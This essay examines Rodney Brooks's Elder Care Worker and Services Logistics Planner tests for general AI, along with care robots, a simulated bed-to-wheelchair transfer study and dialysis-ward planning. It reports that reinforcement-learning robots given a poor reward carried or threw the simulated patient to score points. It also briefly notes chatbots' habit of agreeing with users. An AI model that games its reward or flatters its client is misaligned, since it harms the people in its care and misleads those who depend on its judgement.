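# Rodney Brooks's Elder Care Worker and Services Logistics Planner tests for artificial general intelligence

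## What Brooks wanted to replace, and how the new tests would be judged

In July 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed replacing the Turing test with two imagined AI systems, the Elder Care Worker (ECW) and the Services Logistics Planner (SLP). ECW is a robot that gives an ageing person physical help at home for ten or twenty years and does so as well as a human carer would. SLP is a planner that needs no body. It designs a whole service, such as a hospital's dialysis ward, then defends the design to the client, the insurer and anyone else with a stake in it. Brooks meant both as examples of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with the breadth of human ability, and he holds them to the standard one could expect of a person in similar circumstances.

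Brooks was a professor at MIT for many years and co-founded iRobot, which developed the Roomba vacuum cleaner. In the mid-1980s he started behaviour-based robotics, in which a robot runs many simple links from sensing to action in parallel instead of first building a complete internal model of its surroundings. He shares the field's old ambition of human-level AI and suspects that it will take centuries.

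Brooks made the proposal in a four-part essay on his blog. All four parts appeared on 15 July 2018, according to the list in Hauert's *Rodney Brooks on the future of robotics and AI* (2018). In the first, *Steps Toward Super Intelligence I, How We Got Here*, he reviews four approaches to AI: symbolic reasoning, neural networks, traditional robotics and his own behaviour-based robotics. He scores each from one to three on several strengths, then jokingly adds a human child, who gets six hundred points in total against eight or nine for each approach. The second part, *Steps Toward Super Intelligence II, Beyond the Turing Test*, introduces the two jobs. The third describes seven abilities that AI lacked, and the last, *Steps Toward Super Intelligence IV, Things to Work on Now*, covers what researchers should do about them.

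### The test he wanted to retire

Alan Turing opened a 1950 paper by asking whether machines can think, then replaced the question with a game. A judge exchanges typed messages with an unseen person and an unseen machine and tries to tell which is which. The machine does well if judges regularly mistake it for the person. Brooks thinks Turing used the game as a rhetorical device to work through objections to thinking machines, and doubts that Turing meant it as a benchmark. He says the press made it one. Serious researchers mostly ignored the tournaments that followed, and eventually "pretty dumb chat bots" began to win them.

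That last complaint needs a small correction, because a weak chatbot could win the best-known tournament, the Loebner Prize, without coming near to passing the test. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What is AGI?* (2013), a program would have to fool roughly half the judges over thirty minutes of free conversation, with sound and pictures as well as text, to take the $100,000 prize. As of 2013 no program had won even the $25,000 prize below it. But the organisers also gave a smaller award every year to the best entrant, however poor.

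By 2026, some academics were arguing that some AI systems had reached Turing-test level and were in places comparable to human experts, according to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a summary of the debate. Nobody would call these programs dumb in the way Brooks meant. But his broader complaint still holds, because a typed conversation tests only part of what people can do and leaves out, for instance, everything that needs hands.

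### Why two jobs

Brooks finds the question of what makes an agent generally intelligent "murky", and he picked two applications to make it concrete. Only the Elder Care Worker needs a body, but both systems must deal with people who have their own wishes and change their minds. He also stipulates that the dialysis ward in the Services Logistics Planner test is the first anyone has designed, so a program has no earlier examples to learn from.

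Brooks says he could just as well have chosen other occupations, because most human work is similarly complex and subtle. He offers little argument for this, and the history of AI gives some reason for caution. As MIRI recalls, Allen Newell and his colleagues wrote in 1958 that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect. Computers later beat the best players without doing so. Driving also seemed to require general intelligence, until Google's engineers removed much of the difficulty by mapping the roads in fine detail beforehand. Brooks assumes that homes and hospital wards leave less room for such shortcuts. That is plausible, but the assumption has to be judged separately for each job, and for many jobs it is likely to be wrong.

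### Performance and competence

Brooks's choice of jobs rests on a distinction between performance and competence, which he had drawn in an earlier post on the mistakes people make in predicting AI. Performance is doing well on one task, while competence is the general ability that doing so would imply in a person.

His example in Part I is a photograph that *The New York Times* printed in November 2014 with a caption written by a Google program, "A group of young people playing a game of Frisbee". A person who could write that caption could also say what shape a Frisbee is, roughly how far someone can throw one, whether a three-month-old can play, and whether a Frisbee is edible. The program's neural network could answer none of these questions. It had learned to map coloured pixels to strings of words and had no way to take in a question, and Brooks argues that what it had learned did not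 include the knowledge needed to answer. Readers who were amazed by the caption had assumed that the program had the knowledge and abilities of a person who could write it.

Current chatbots that accept images answer these questions easily, so the example is dated, though the reasoning behind it is less so. An examiner who infers a wide ability from a narrow result relies on long experience of how abilities cluster in people. A machine may reach the same result by another route, so the examiner has to check its other abilities separately. Jobs appealed to Brooks because a long one tests many of those abilities in the ordinary course of the work.

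### Who decides that a system has passed

Brooks argues that people will find out whether ECW and SLP systems do their jobs well only by challenging them continuously over many years, just as nobody gets a PhD by passing a single multiple-choice test. He mentions the share of judges fooled in the Turing test, the result of a robot soccer match, and the finishing time in the DARPA Grand Challenge, a race for driverless vehicles that the US defence research agency ran, but gives no comparable score or result for ECW and SLP.

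The comparison with a PhD is good up to a point, but examiners decide whether a PhD candidate passes, and Part II names no one to judge the new tests. In Part IV, Brooks leaves that judgement to the market. He can imagine competitions for the two jobs but fears that entrants would game them, as they gamed the Turing test, so he is content to let buyers choose the best versions. He then rules out "tests or competitions" for ECW and SLP altogether, even though he introduced them two instalments earlier under the heading "The Two New Tests".

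Read charitably, the two answers are the same, with customers as the people who do the challenging. A family that lives with a bad robot for a year will send it back, and a year at home tests it more thoroughly than an afternoon at a competition. But buyers compare products with one another and weigh quality against price, while the standard in Part II is a human carer. The best ECW on sale might be much worse than a carer and still sell very well, because carers are expensive or unavailable. Brooks gives a precedent in Part I, where he credits behaviour-based robotics with more than 20 million robots in people's homes and complains that outsiders tell him they were promised super-intelligent robots and got vacuum cleaners. Buyers chose those robots for sensible reasons, but their choice is not evidence of general intelligence.

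Sellers can game a market too. Brooks complains in the same essay that some companies quietly use human staff to handle the cases their AI can't. An ECW with a remote operator behind it could satisfy its customers for years. Customers would have even less evidence for judging an SLP, since a hospital builds one ward and never sees the ward that a rival planner would have designed. Each sale would also make the task less novel, which weakens the test, because after forty dialysis wards there would again be a stock of examples to draw on. Sales would show that a system is useful, but somebody would still have to compare it with a person.

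### Four goals taken from childhood

Tests that take years to evaluate also give researchers little guidance in the meantime. Cohen (2005), in *If Not Turing's Test, Then What?*, listed helping researchers make progress as one mark of a good test. He also found it paradoxical that critics of Turing's test tend to demand an even more encompassing one. Brooks does this too, but he also offers intermediate goals, which are four abilities of children that he thinks both ECW and SLP will need.

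The first is the object recognition of a two-year-old, who will call something a chair even if it has the wrong number of legs, is made of an unfamiliar material and is only big enough for a doll. The second is the language understanding of a four-year-old, who can tell when a remark in a group of three or four people is meant for her, even if nobody has said her name. The third is the manual dexterity of a six-year-old, who can look at a new object and judge fairly reliably whether to lift it with one hand, with two, with both arms and the stomach, or not at all.

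Brooks describes a standard experiment on the social understanding of an eight-year-old, called the false-belief task. A child and another person both see a toy elephant in Box A. The other person leaves the room, and the experimenter moves the elephant to Box B while the child watches. The child is then asked where the person will look for the elephant on returning. A child with the relevant understanding says Box A, because the person believes the elephant is still there.

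Brooks refuses to define the goals by tests of this sort. He wants generally informed people to judge an AI system after spending a long time with it and with children of the right age, and he compares the lack of a formal definition to the way most people understand art or pornography. Yet he explains social understanding with an experiment that has a right answer. A program could give that answer because it had read about the experiment, which illustrates his own point about performance. Still, it seems hard to discuss the goals for long without such experiments.

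Nilsson's (2010) history of AI lists the same four goals at the same ages and attributes them to Brooks, so he attached ECW and SLP to a research programme he already had. Of the four, language has probably advanced most since 2018. Brooks compared the four-year-old with the Amazon Echo and Google Home of the day, and stressed that a child can keep track of context over many minutes of talk and follow incomplete sentences. Chatbots now do both, but much of the rest of his description, such as reading a speaker's gaze to see whose turn it is, does not come up in a typed exchange.

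### The missing pass mark

A system can fail these tests even though they have no pass mark. A robot that can't get a frail man out of bed has failed as an ECW, and comparing a system with a competent person settles many such cases. A sceptic could still say that without a pass mark, no system can pass and the judge is free to move the line.

The objection is strongest when it comes to deciding whether a system has passed. Programs eventually could answer the Frisbee questions, but a determined sceptic can always write six more, and Brooks's scheme has no rule for when to stop. He had also published dated predictions in January 2018, so he has a personal stake in what counts as passing.

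Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) argue in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* that human intelligence is so varied that a comprehensive and fine-grained measure of AGI is practically impossible. Brooks has accepted this. They also warn that researchers must specify the agent, its tasks and its environment well, because otherwise someone may give a convincing demonstration that is hard to repeat or compare with others. Brooks has done little to specify these for his tests.

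Brooks's defence is that people game whatever they can measure. He dislikes research competitions generally, and blames them for groupthink and for effort wasted on exploiting the rules. He nevertheless contributed eight challenges to a 1996 panel, *Challenge Problems for Artificial Intelligence*, whose organisers hoped for well-defined problems to serve as benchmarks. The chatbot tournaments support his objection to competitions, but two other cases in his essay count against it. He says that DARPA's urban race for driverless vehicles led directly to all the current work on self-driving cars. In Part I, he also describes rapid progress on getting robots to build a map while tracking their own position on it, once researchers had a formal definition of the problem and were competing on performance.

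So fixed measures can drive research. But gaming makes a good score weak evidence of general intelligence, and Brooks is right to distrust any single number as proof of it. That is a reason to keep the daily tasks open and unannounced. The judges could still name the homes, the length of the trial and the human carers for comparison before it starts, since a builder would gain little from knowing them.

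The academics whose case Daily Nous summarises view evidence much as Brooks does. They say that no single test is definitive, but that evidence accumulates, as it does when people judge one another. They add that judges should not demand more of machines than of humans. Brooks's comparison with a person in similar circumstances implies the same rule, but does not specify who would apply it.

### Nilsson's employment test

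Brooks was not the first to propose jobs as a test. Nils Nilsson, the Stanford researcher who wrote the history mentioned above, proposed an "employment test" in *AI Magazine* in 2005, also as a replacement for Turing's. To pass, programs must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and Nilsson measures progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines can perform acceptably. He took his examples from America's Job Bank, which listed more than 1,500 jobs, according to his lecture slides, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (2008). The sample included Home Health Aide, thirteen years before ECW, and Meeting and Convention Planner, which loosely resembles SLP but is much more modest. In a reply reproduced in Foresight Institute's *robo habilis*, Nilsson asked colleagues who might find the test far too difficult what they thought human-level AI meant, given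 that humans do all of those things.

Nilsson's test gives a numerical score, which Brooks's tests lack, and covers far more kinds of work. The score is partly subjective, because someone must decide what "acceptably" means for a home health aide. It also rises when engineers build a separate narrow machine for each job. Nilsson recognized this, and in the abstract that Adams and colleagues quote, he argues for general-purpose systems that can learn any of thousands of jobs. Brooks's tests have a similar problem. ECW and SLP are two agents, and if a different program did each job, the generality of each program would depend on how much its job demands.

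MIRI suggests making the fraction more precise by setting a vocational exam for each job, like the written and driving exams for a commercial licence. Brooks would presumably object that such exams measure performance. Examiners keep them short because they can assume so much about a human candidate.

Brooks and Nilsson differ most over the market's role in judging their tests. MIRI notes that Nilsson refined his test later in the same paper to require only the capability to automate a job, whether or not anyone does so. One of his reasons was that many present jobs will disappear, as buggy-whip making did. If a robot cared for old people as well as any human but insurers refused to pay for it, the robot would pass Nilsson's test, but there would never be a verdict under Brooks's arrangement.

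An older challenge of Nilsson's, from 1996, is closer to ECW and avoids some of its vagueness. Nilsson asked for a robot to run errands in an ordinary office building that had not been specially equipped for robots. It would have to do, or learn to do, any task the occupants might reasonably expect of a machine with its sensors and limbs, including tasks its programmers had not anticipated. It would also have to work for a year without returning to the factory for reprogramming. The daily work is very open-ended, as Brooks wanted, but the trial ends after a year, and the robot fails if it has to go back sooner.

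## What the Elder Care Worker must do, and what care robots can do

Brooks imagines a robot assigned permanently to the house of an older man called Rodney. Early on, Rodney needs the robot to get things down from high kitchen shelves. Years later he may need it to lift him off the toilet, and by then he may no longer be able to say clearly what he wants.

### Knowing the household

The robot first has to know who everybody is. It must tell family from friends and regular visitors from strangers, keep track of who is in the house, and recognise a caller who should not come in. It can't require a full view of each face, so it has to use clues such as clothing, as people do. It also has to learn which facts about a person never change, because a robot that kept asking about them would be hard to live with. Brooks complains that his bank's cash machines have offered him the option of using Spanish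 for over thirty years.

The robot must also track what each person knows and ought to know. Brooks imagines it whispering to Rodney's daughter, as she arrives, that he is cranky today. He may be reacting badly to a medicine, or someone may have called one of his 25-year-old blog predictions too pessimistic. The robot should tell the daughter about the medicine, but it should tell a delivery driver about neither. The daughter may also have old information about his health, so the robot needs the eight-year-old's understanding of other people's beliefs that Brooks calls for. It must also keep up with how people change over the years, since a grandchild who is a baby when it arrives may be a doctor before it leaves.

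The housework takes judgement too. The robot has to know that a used tissue on the floor goes in the bin but a sock doesn't. It may have to cook and decide what Rodney should eat. Sometimes it should not help, because he needs to stay active, and it has to judge whether encouraging him is good for him or merely unkind.

Language models have made some of this look much easier than it did in 2018. A current chatbot can give sensible advice on what to tell a worried daughter, but only after someone describes the family to it. ECW would have to learn about the family by living with them.

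### "The red thing over there"

As Rodney ages he starts to lose nouns, and asks for "the red thing over there". To find it, the robot needs colour constancy, the ability to see an object as the same colour under different lighting. The difficulty is easy to state. At each wavelength $\lambda$, the light that reaches a camera from a matt surface is roughly

$$C(\lambda) = E(\lambda)\,R(\lambda),$$

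where $E$ is the light falling on the surface and $R$ is the fraction that the surface reflects. The word "red" is mostly about $R$, but the camera measures only $C$, and that only in three broad bands. A white cup under an orange lamp can send the camera the same light as an orange cup under a white one. People resolve the ambiguity from the rest of the scene, usually without noticing that there was any.

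In 2018 Brooks called deep-learning vision systems terrible at colour constancy. But *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) observes that image labelling improved radically after engineers dropped their explicit models of colour constancy and let networks learn from examples. So colour constancy may matter less as a separate component than he once thought.

The rest of the phrase is harder to interpret, because "thing" could be anything and "over there" depends on where Rodney is looking and what he was doing a minute ago. Brooks expects his ways of talking around missing words to be so personal that they couldn't be learned from other elderly people's speech, however large the data set. Language models can now pick up a person's habits from the conversation itself, so this is less of an obstacle than it was, at least while Rodney's speech still has some pattern.

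### The wet pyjamas

One morning the robot helps Rodney out of bed and finds that his pyjamas are wet. Rodney sees that it has noticed and asks it not to tell his children or his doctor. Brooks asks, but doesn't answer, when the robot should keep the secret and when it should tell them for Rodney's own good.

The robot must consider much more than it can see from the pyjamas. One accident after a late cup of tea is Rodney's own business. Three in a week, with a fever, could mean an infection, and then his doctor should know. Whether to tell his children is a separate question, because Rodney may fear, perhaps correctly, that they will use the news to move him out of his house. The robot must also consider whether he understands the risk he is taking, and how telling others would affect the next accident. If Rodney feels betrayed, he will hide it or refuse help getting up.

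Brooks expects early care robots to handle such cases with built-in rules that need only simple perception, and he thinks they will seem rigid and sometimes inhuman. For example, a robot that reports every wet bed will humiliate Rodney over spilled tea, while one that never reports without permission will keep quiet about the infection. He expects a robot with human-level intelligence to make a more nuanced decision and explain how it weighed the two sides. Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, which begin by forbidding a robot to harm a human or let one come to harm, don't help because, as Brooks points out, no robot of the time could perceive enough, or predict people well enough, to obey them.

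Brooks is a little hard on rules, though. Human carers follow them too, partly so that their clients know in advance what will stay private. If Rodney had said while he was well, "tell my doctor, never my children", a robot that followed this instruction might respect him more than one that decided again each morning whom to tell.

The case is harder when Rodney changes his mind after he has begun to decline. Brooks says that the robot may then have to change whose instructions it mainly follows, but he doesn't say how it would know when to switch. A legal document can name the daughter as decision-maker from a certain date, but confusion comes and goes, and a man who can no longer manage his bank account may still be competent to refuse a bath. The robot would have to decide whose instructions to follow on each question separately. Brooks adds that it might need to work out how to pay its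 own support bills if Rodney's finances are in disarray, which would give it a conflict of interest in judging his competence.

### Contact with a frail body

People who can no longer get in and out of bed alone often have to leave home. Brooks thinks a robot could put this off for years by helping with that one task twice a day. In the bathroom, the robot would start with spoken advice, then stand closer, then hold Rodney up, and eventually help with wiping.

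In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) explains the difficulty by distinguishing between situated and embodied systems, as he has since 1991. A situated system responds to the world as it is now instead of to an abstract description of it. An embodied system has a body, and its actions immediately change what it senses. A care robot has to be both. A robot with an expressive face that converses well is situated but hardly embodied, because it never touches anything. A robot that moves its limbs to stop itself spinning when someone throws it into the air is embodied but not situated. A program that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers is neither situated nor embodied.

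Suppose Rodney leans on the robot as he stands up. The robot detects a push on its arm and has a fraction of a second to determine whether he is steadying himself or starting to fall. If it stiffens, it may bruise him, and if it gives way, he may fall. Its response also changes his next movement, which may be a frightened one. A good carer talks him through standing up, but that helps less as his language declines. According to Brooks, no current robot has force sensing and control remotely good enough to help him up safely and comfortably.

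Robots that walk on two legs also fall over. They balance by pumping energy into their joints, and a falling robot's metal legs can swing fast enough to injure someone. Doubling every length of a robot multiplies its mass, and the energy it needs for the same movements, by $2^3 = 8$, so small humanoids that seem harmless are a poor guide to large ones. Brooks advises people to stay three metres away from a full-size walking robot. Lightweight models are safer, but they can't hold anyone up. A robot on wheels avoids much of this danger but needs some way to deal with stairs.

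### Can robots learn to do it?

Several companies hope robots will learn dexterity, the skilled use of the hands, from large amounts of data, as language models learned to write. In 2025, Figure and Tesla both said they would train humanoids on video of people doing everyday tasks. Brooks argues that the companies are collecting the wrong data and learning the wrong thing from it.

Brooks's best evidence about the limits of video data is a pair of films from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University. A woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbles repeatedly and takes about four times as long, although she can see just as well as before. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors that detect light pressure, around 1,000 of them in each fingertip, and video doesn't record what they detect.

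Brooks points out that engineers had already structured the supposedly raw data behind machine learning's famous successes in speech recognition, image labelling and language modelling. They had cut speech into short frames and frequency bands, arranged pixels so that neighbouring points in an image stayed next to each other, and split text into common fragments of words. Much of this came from older technology for sending speech, pictures and writing to people elsewhere, but nobody has comparable technology for recording touch and playing it back.

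As for learning the wrong thing, most projects train a policy, a rule that goes directly from what the sensors register now to what the robot does now. People seem to follow a plan for the whole task and adjust it by touch as they go.

All this is evidence against learning from video, but much weaker evidence against learning in general. Brooks praises an MIT project in which a person wears a glove attached to a robot hand and controls its fingers while the system records the robot's touch readings. When a reader objected that machines could learn from other sensors, he replied that he didn't dispute that. Yet in the January scorecard he says that machine learning will not provide the abilities that elder care needs, and that the remaining problems are in design, materials and engineering. In the same post he admits that his argument against learning as such "may not hold up". He also has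 a commercial interest, since his company sells wheeled warehouse robots and investors have asked him why it continues when humanoids are coming.

Another reader raised what is probably the best argument for the robot-learning side. Language models mastered language from text alone, which sceptics had long thought impossible because words refer to things that a machine has never seen or felt. Brooks concedes that this surprised him. Robots might learn dexterity despite similar doubts. But the same reader pointed out that the internet supplied the text for language models, and no comparable source of data exists for hands.

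### A robot that lifts a mannequin

One way round the shortage of data is to let the robot practise in simulation. Miller, Almheiri and colleagues (2026, *Into My Arms*) used simulation to teach AIREC, a wheeled humanoid with 35 controllable joints and directions of movement, to move a person from a bed to a wheelchair. They gave it no human examples to copy and used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually favours those that earn reward.

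The choice of reward turned out to matter a great deal. In one version the program earned its transport reward simply for getting the simulated person closer to a distant wheelchair. Of five training runs, one carried the person upside down by the ankles, two threw the person into the air, one flipped the person right over, and one succeeded. Miller and colleagues then changed the guidance part of the reward to

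$$R = R_{\text{reach}} + \frac{1}{1+e^{(d-d_0)/k}}\,R_{\text{path}}.$$

The first term rewards the robot for bringing its arms and body close to chosen points on the person. The second rewards it for moving the person along a rough path, and this reward is multiplied by a gate that depends on $d$, the largest gap between the robot's hands or lower arms and their matching points. The gate is nearly 1 while the robot holds the person closely and falls towards 0 as $d$ grows well beyond $d_0$, here 30 centimetres, with $k$ setting how sharply it falls. The transport reward falls with it, so the robot no longer gains by throwing the person.

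With this reward, all five runs carried the person in a similar, sensible way after about an hour of training on one consumer graphics card. In simulation, the method was tested on bodies from 11 to 33 kg and from 115 to 180 cm, and it mostly succeeded even at the extremes of height. When the researchers added random shoves of 300 to 500 newtons to the chest, the robot learned to hold the person more tightly, although the reward had no term for doing so.

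The physical trial was much more modest than the simulation. AIREC moved a 155 cm mannequin that weighed only 15 kg, perhaps a third of what a person of that height weighs, with its wrists and knees loosely tied together. The robot worked open loop, replaying motions from the simulation at a third of the speed without correcting them for anything it sensed, so the trial did not test the adaptability that made the simulated results impressive. It did complete the transfer with nobody intervening, which the researchers believe is a first for a humanoid. But the same motion sometimes failed, and the researchers don't say how often. In another Tokyo laboratory test, which a visiting researcher describes in QOSHE's *Even in Japan, robots are a long way from being fully‑fledged carers* (2026), engineers had repeated a mannequin lift hundreds of times over several weeks, also with mixed results.

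Still, AIREC is evidence against Brooks's unqualified statement about machine learning. An expert operator, controlling AIREC by moving a puppet that it copied, could not lift the mannequin reliably because it slipped faster than the operator could react. Machine learning produced a way to use the robot's body that the expert had not found. Miller and colleagues do agree with Brooks about touch, however. They call touch sensing over the whole body "imperative" for future versions. They also say that a typical neural network comes with no guarantee that a small change in its situation won't produce a dangerous movement.

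Between 2006 and 2015, several Japanese robots moved real people from beds to chairs, with a caregiver doing key parts of the job, such as lifting the legs. *CART-MPC* (2025), a paper on coordinating transfer equipment, reports that some machines of this type could carry up to 80 kg, but it still finds a large gap between what people need and what is available. Unlike the older robots, AIREC works alone, but it can carry only about 35 kg.

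### Robots already at work

The care robots that people live with mostly avoid lifting. In *The elderly and injured are using robots as home care support*, Matt O'Brien (2026) of the Associated Press reports on his visit to Brian and Brenda Marquis in New Hampshire, who live with a robot they call Robbie. A University of New Hampshire laboratory runs the robot, a wheeled machine that some people have likened to a coat rack. The model sells for nearly $30,000, and its usual version has a gripper that can fetch a water bottle and hold it for someone to drink. Robbie reminds Brian, who has dementia and a brain injury, to eat, drink and take his medicine. It also leads him through exercise videos and prompts him to wash once he is in the bathroom.

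Robbie is close to the rule-following early version that Brooks predicted. The laboratory programmed the care routine, which hangs on the couple's wall, and Robbie asks Brian to answer yes or no. Brian doesn't seem to find it inhuman. He told O'Brien that the washing reminders "set me free almost", and Brenda says that the robot saves her hours of work a day and lets her leave him at home while she shops. One satisfied couple with support from a university laboratory is weak evidence. But Robbie already does the first stage of Brooks's bathroom sequence, the spoken coaching, although it can't hold anybody up.

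Humanoids in care facilities have done less than their publicity suggests. The Japanese company ZEALS tested its wheeled D1 in a Tokyo care facility in September 2026. The Chinese report *倒水手抖、拎不起水壶！日本护理机器人首测翻车* (凤凰网, 2026), which does not name its own source, says the robot understood spoken requests and fetched things, but struggled to lift a glass jug, shook as it poured, and failed several times. In March, ZEALS (2026) had announced a successful three-day hospital trial of another humanoid, which it tested on walking, guiding people and making deliveries. Those tasks mostly don't require a robot to control its force while the weight in its hand changes, as pouring a drink does.

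Some developers no longer aim to have robots do the carer's job. 서 (2026), in *'세탁물 정리하는 로봇, 삼킴 살피는 AI' 日 돌봄 해법은[르포]*, reports from Japan on a robot that shakes out a T-shirt and spreads it on the floor. Its makers want robots to take over work that care staff need not do themselves, so that staff are free to attend to the people in their care. Other developers still want robots to do the intimate tasks. NVIDIA quotes a researcher on Japan's Moonshot programme, which also funded the AIREC work, who wants robots to change diapers and help with baths and meals. Brooks now recommends something in between, a specialised machine that can safely move an elderly person and works alongside a human carer. It would be very useful, but it would not be an ECW. In 2018 he forecast that no robot would give physical help across several such tasks before 2028, and nothing on show in late 2026 suggests that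 one will do so sooner.

### A test of intelligence or of motors?

Stephen Hawking was a brilliant physicist, but he would have failed the test because he was paralysed and could not have lifted Rodney out of bed. A robot's failure may also be weak evidence about its intelligence. For example, AIREC's motors are rated at 220 newton-metres of torque, but Miller and colleagues calculate that holding a 50 kg person half a metre away would take about 375 at each shoulder. Stronger motors would let the same software lift heavier people without making it more intelligent.

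Brooks has answered a version of this objection. A reader of his dexterity essay mentioned a woman who has had no sense of touch since birth and still holds a job. Brooks replied that she lives a remarkably independent life but could not do factory work or nursing, and that many people without arms live great lives but can't do factory jobs either unless someone restructures the work. His reply is a fair answer to companies that promise a robot for every manual job, but it also implies that a person can be fully intelligent without the dexterity that ECW demands.

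Having a skilled person control the same robot can partly separate the limits of its body from those of its software. If the person can do the job through that body and the software can't, the software is at fault. AIREC's operator failed, so its body or its controls were part of the problem. Software would still need some of a carer's physical skill, such as feeling Rodney begin to slip and shifting its grip. But much of what Brooks asks for, including the decision about the pyjamas, needs no strength. Judges could test that part now by letting the software see and hear the household and direct a human carer, who would do the lifting.

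## What the Services Logistics Planner must do, and what AI planners can do

The Services Logistics Planner has no arms, so weak motors can't explain its failures. Brooks asks it to plan a dialysis ward in a fixed space in an existing hospital. Dialysis machines clean the blood of people whose kidneys have failed. Most patients come three times a week for about four hours, and without treatment they soon die.

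### From the client's files to a ward

The client explains the job to SLP aloud and sends it documents, spreadsheets, slides, scanned images and film. SLP returns instructions for the builders, a list of equipment with a place for each item, a staffing plan, an estimate of supplies, and an analysis of how people will behave in the finished ward. It also sets the opening hours and decides how many relatives may come with each patient. To move an entrance, it must petition the hospital and work out how the change would affect people walking through other departments.

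A single corridor can be hard to plan. It has to be wide enough for a new machine and clear enough for a doctor in a hurry. Cleaners need to get through it, as do patients who fall ill during treatment and have to go to another ward. Visitors must stay out of some areas, but Brooks doesn't want them to feel locked in.

Brooks cares most about needs that the client never mentions. SLP won't find in any specification that people get bored, or that a woman attached to a dialysis machine gets bored differently from the husband waiting for her. She will want some privacy, while he will want something to eat and some idea of when she will finish. Many dialysis patients have to limit salt, potassium and fluids, so a snack machine that suits him could be bad for her. The nurses need somewhere to take a break. SLP has to infer these needs from its knowledge of people.

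This part of the job has become much easier since 2018. People have written at length about hospital waiting rooms, and a current chatbot will usually bring up boredom and privacy by itself when asked for a ward plan. Choosing between needs is harder. Patients might like partitions between the chairs, but nurses have to see at once if somebody faints. If a plan just recommends both privacy and visibility, the builder still has to decide how to balance them.

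SLP must then answer questions about the design. An insurer wants models of how many patients the ward can treat and of the risks to them, proof that the design meets the fire code, and safety certificates for the materials. The client wants to save money through "value engineering", a euphemism for cutting things out of a design. SLP must accept the harmless cuts and argue against the dangerous ones. Chatbots have a reputation for agreeing with their users, which would be a weakness in this task.

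### Counting the chairs

Take an illustrative ward, with invented numbers. Sixty patients need three sessions a week each, and every chair can serve three shifts a day on six days. The number of chairs is

$$\frac{60 \times 3}{3 \times 6} = \frac{180}{18} = 10.$$

The patients need 30 sessions a day. Ten chairs can provide that many if everyone arrives on time and no machine breaks. Twelve chairs can provide 36, which leaves six spare for people delayed by a storm.

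Any spreadsheet can do the arithmetic so far. But the six spare sessions are less useful than they look, because there are only two in each shift. Suppose half the patients come on Monday, Wednesday and Friday and the others on Tuesday, Thursday and Saturday, and a snowstorm on Monday keeps all ten evening patients at home. There is no later shift that day, so Monday's spare sessions don't help. Six of the ten can come on Tuesday. The other four must wait for their usual session on Wednesday evening, five days after their last dialysis on Friday evening.

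In principle, the ward could solve the problem with two more chairs or an extra shift on Tuesday night. The extra shift needs no new chairs, but it does need nurses who are willing to stay late after struggling in through the snow. If the ward does neither, someone has to decide who gets Tuesday's six places. Medical need alone can't settle this, because one of the sickest patients may depend on a daughter who has the car only on Mondays. The client's accountant will also notice that a sixth of the ward's capacity is normally idle and propose removing two chairs, so SLP has to know why those chairs are there and be able to explain it.

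In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence III, Hard Things Today*, Brooks says people check plans like this by running a rough simulation in their heads. He thinks SLP will need to do the same to see whether people can move through its ward as intended. An AI agent can now write a computer simulation instead, which is probably better than imagination for counting chairs, but somebody still has to think of including the storm and the tired nurses. Brooks calls this missing ability common sense, which narrows everything that could happen to what plausibly might, and then to what probably will.

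### The first ward in the world

Brooks expects deep learning enthusiasts to object that SLP needs none of this understanding, because a system could learn to design a perfect facility from thousands of existing ones. He rules this out by stipulating that the ward is the first of its kind, which also lets it represent any "task entirely new to humanity". He doesn't think such tasks are unusual. He says military officers below the rank of general or admiral can expect planning jobs of this size when a conflict breaks out unexpectedly.

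The stipulation worked as a thought experiment, but it would be hard to carry out now. Current models were trained on text about dialysis wards, and telling them to pretend otherwise doesn't remove that knowledge. A developer could train a model from scratch on text with every mention of dialysis removed, but that would be very expensive, and the model would still learn a lot about dialysis indirectly from the remaining text on kidney medicine. A fair test needs a service that doesn't exist yet, such as a clinic for a treatment that regulators have only just approved.

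Even a new kind of clinic would have a lot in common with existing services. Blood-donation centres have reclining chairs, airports have delayed and anxious people, and a system that has read about both can combine what it learned. So a system could still learn from examples under the first-of-its-kind condition, even though it couldn't copy a existing plan. This weakens Brooks's reply to the enthusiasts, but the condition is still useful, because human planners borrow in the same way and choosing what to borrow takes judgement. Brooks doesn't specify how unfamiliar the task should be. If it is too close to existing services, a system could simply copy them, and if it is too remote, no human planner could manage it either.

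### Seattle, 1962

A reader commented under Brooks's essay that people often design new things rather badly and improve them in later versions, and gave Elon Musk's car manufacturing as an example. The reader argued that a planner that took every factor into account and got a dialysis ward right on the first attempt would be superintelligent.

The history of dialysis mostly supports this. The first outpatient dialysis centre opened in Seattle in January 1962 with three beds. Belding Scribner, the doctor behind it, had been keeping patients alive with repeated dialysis since 1960, using a tube that stayed in the arm between sessions. The treatment worked, but three beds could serve only a few of the people who needed it, and the centre let an anonymous committee, mostly people with no medical training, choose among the medically suitable candidates. *Life* magazine described the committee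 that November. Its members had considered factors such as candidates' income and education, and the controversy that followed helped start modern bioethics. By 1964 Scribner's group was also training patients to use machines at home, which cost less.

So an experienced team got the clinical side right, handled one enormous human problem in a way that few people would defend today, and changed the service within a few years. If SLP only has to match a person doing the same job, it may make mistakes on that scale. The reader's objection does hold against another of Brooks's remarks, that SLP must get the details "incredibly correct" for people to be happy with its design. The two standards conflict, and the first is the sensible one for a test of human-level intelligence. Under that standard, SLP should also get some practice beforehand and a chance to revise the service after it opens, as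 Scribner did.

### AI agents on professional projects

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on paid freelance work, including architecture. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it has 240 projects in 23 fields, which took professionals more than 6,000 hours in all, or at least 25 hours each on average. An agent gets the client's brief and files and works alone. Human judges then compare its work with the professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which the agent did at least as well.

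Scores have risen fast. The best agent scored 2.5% when the test came out, and by mid-2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026) reports that Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.2, scored 41.3% in November, about twice the score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

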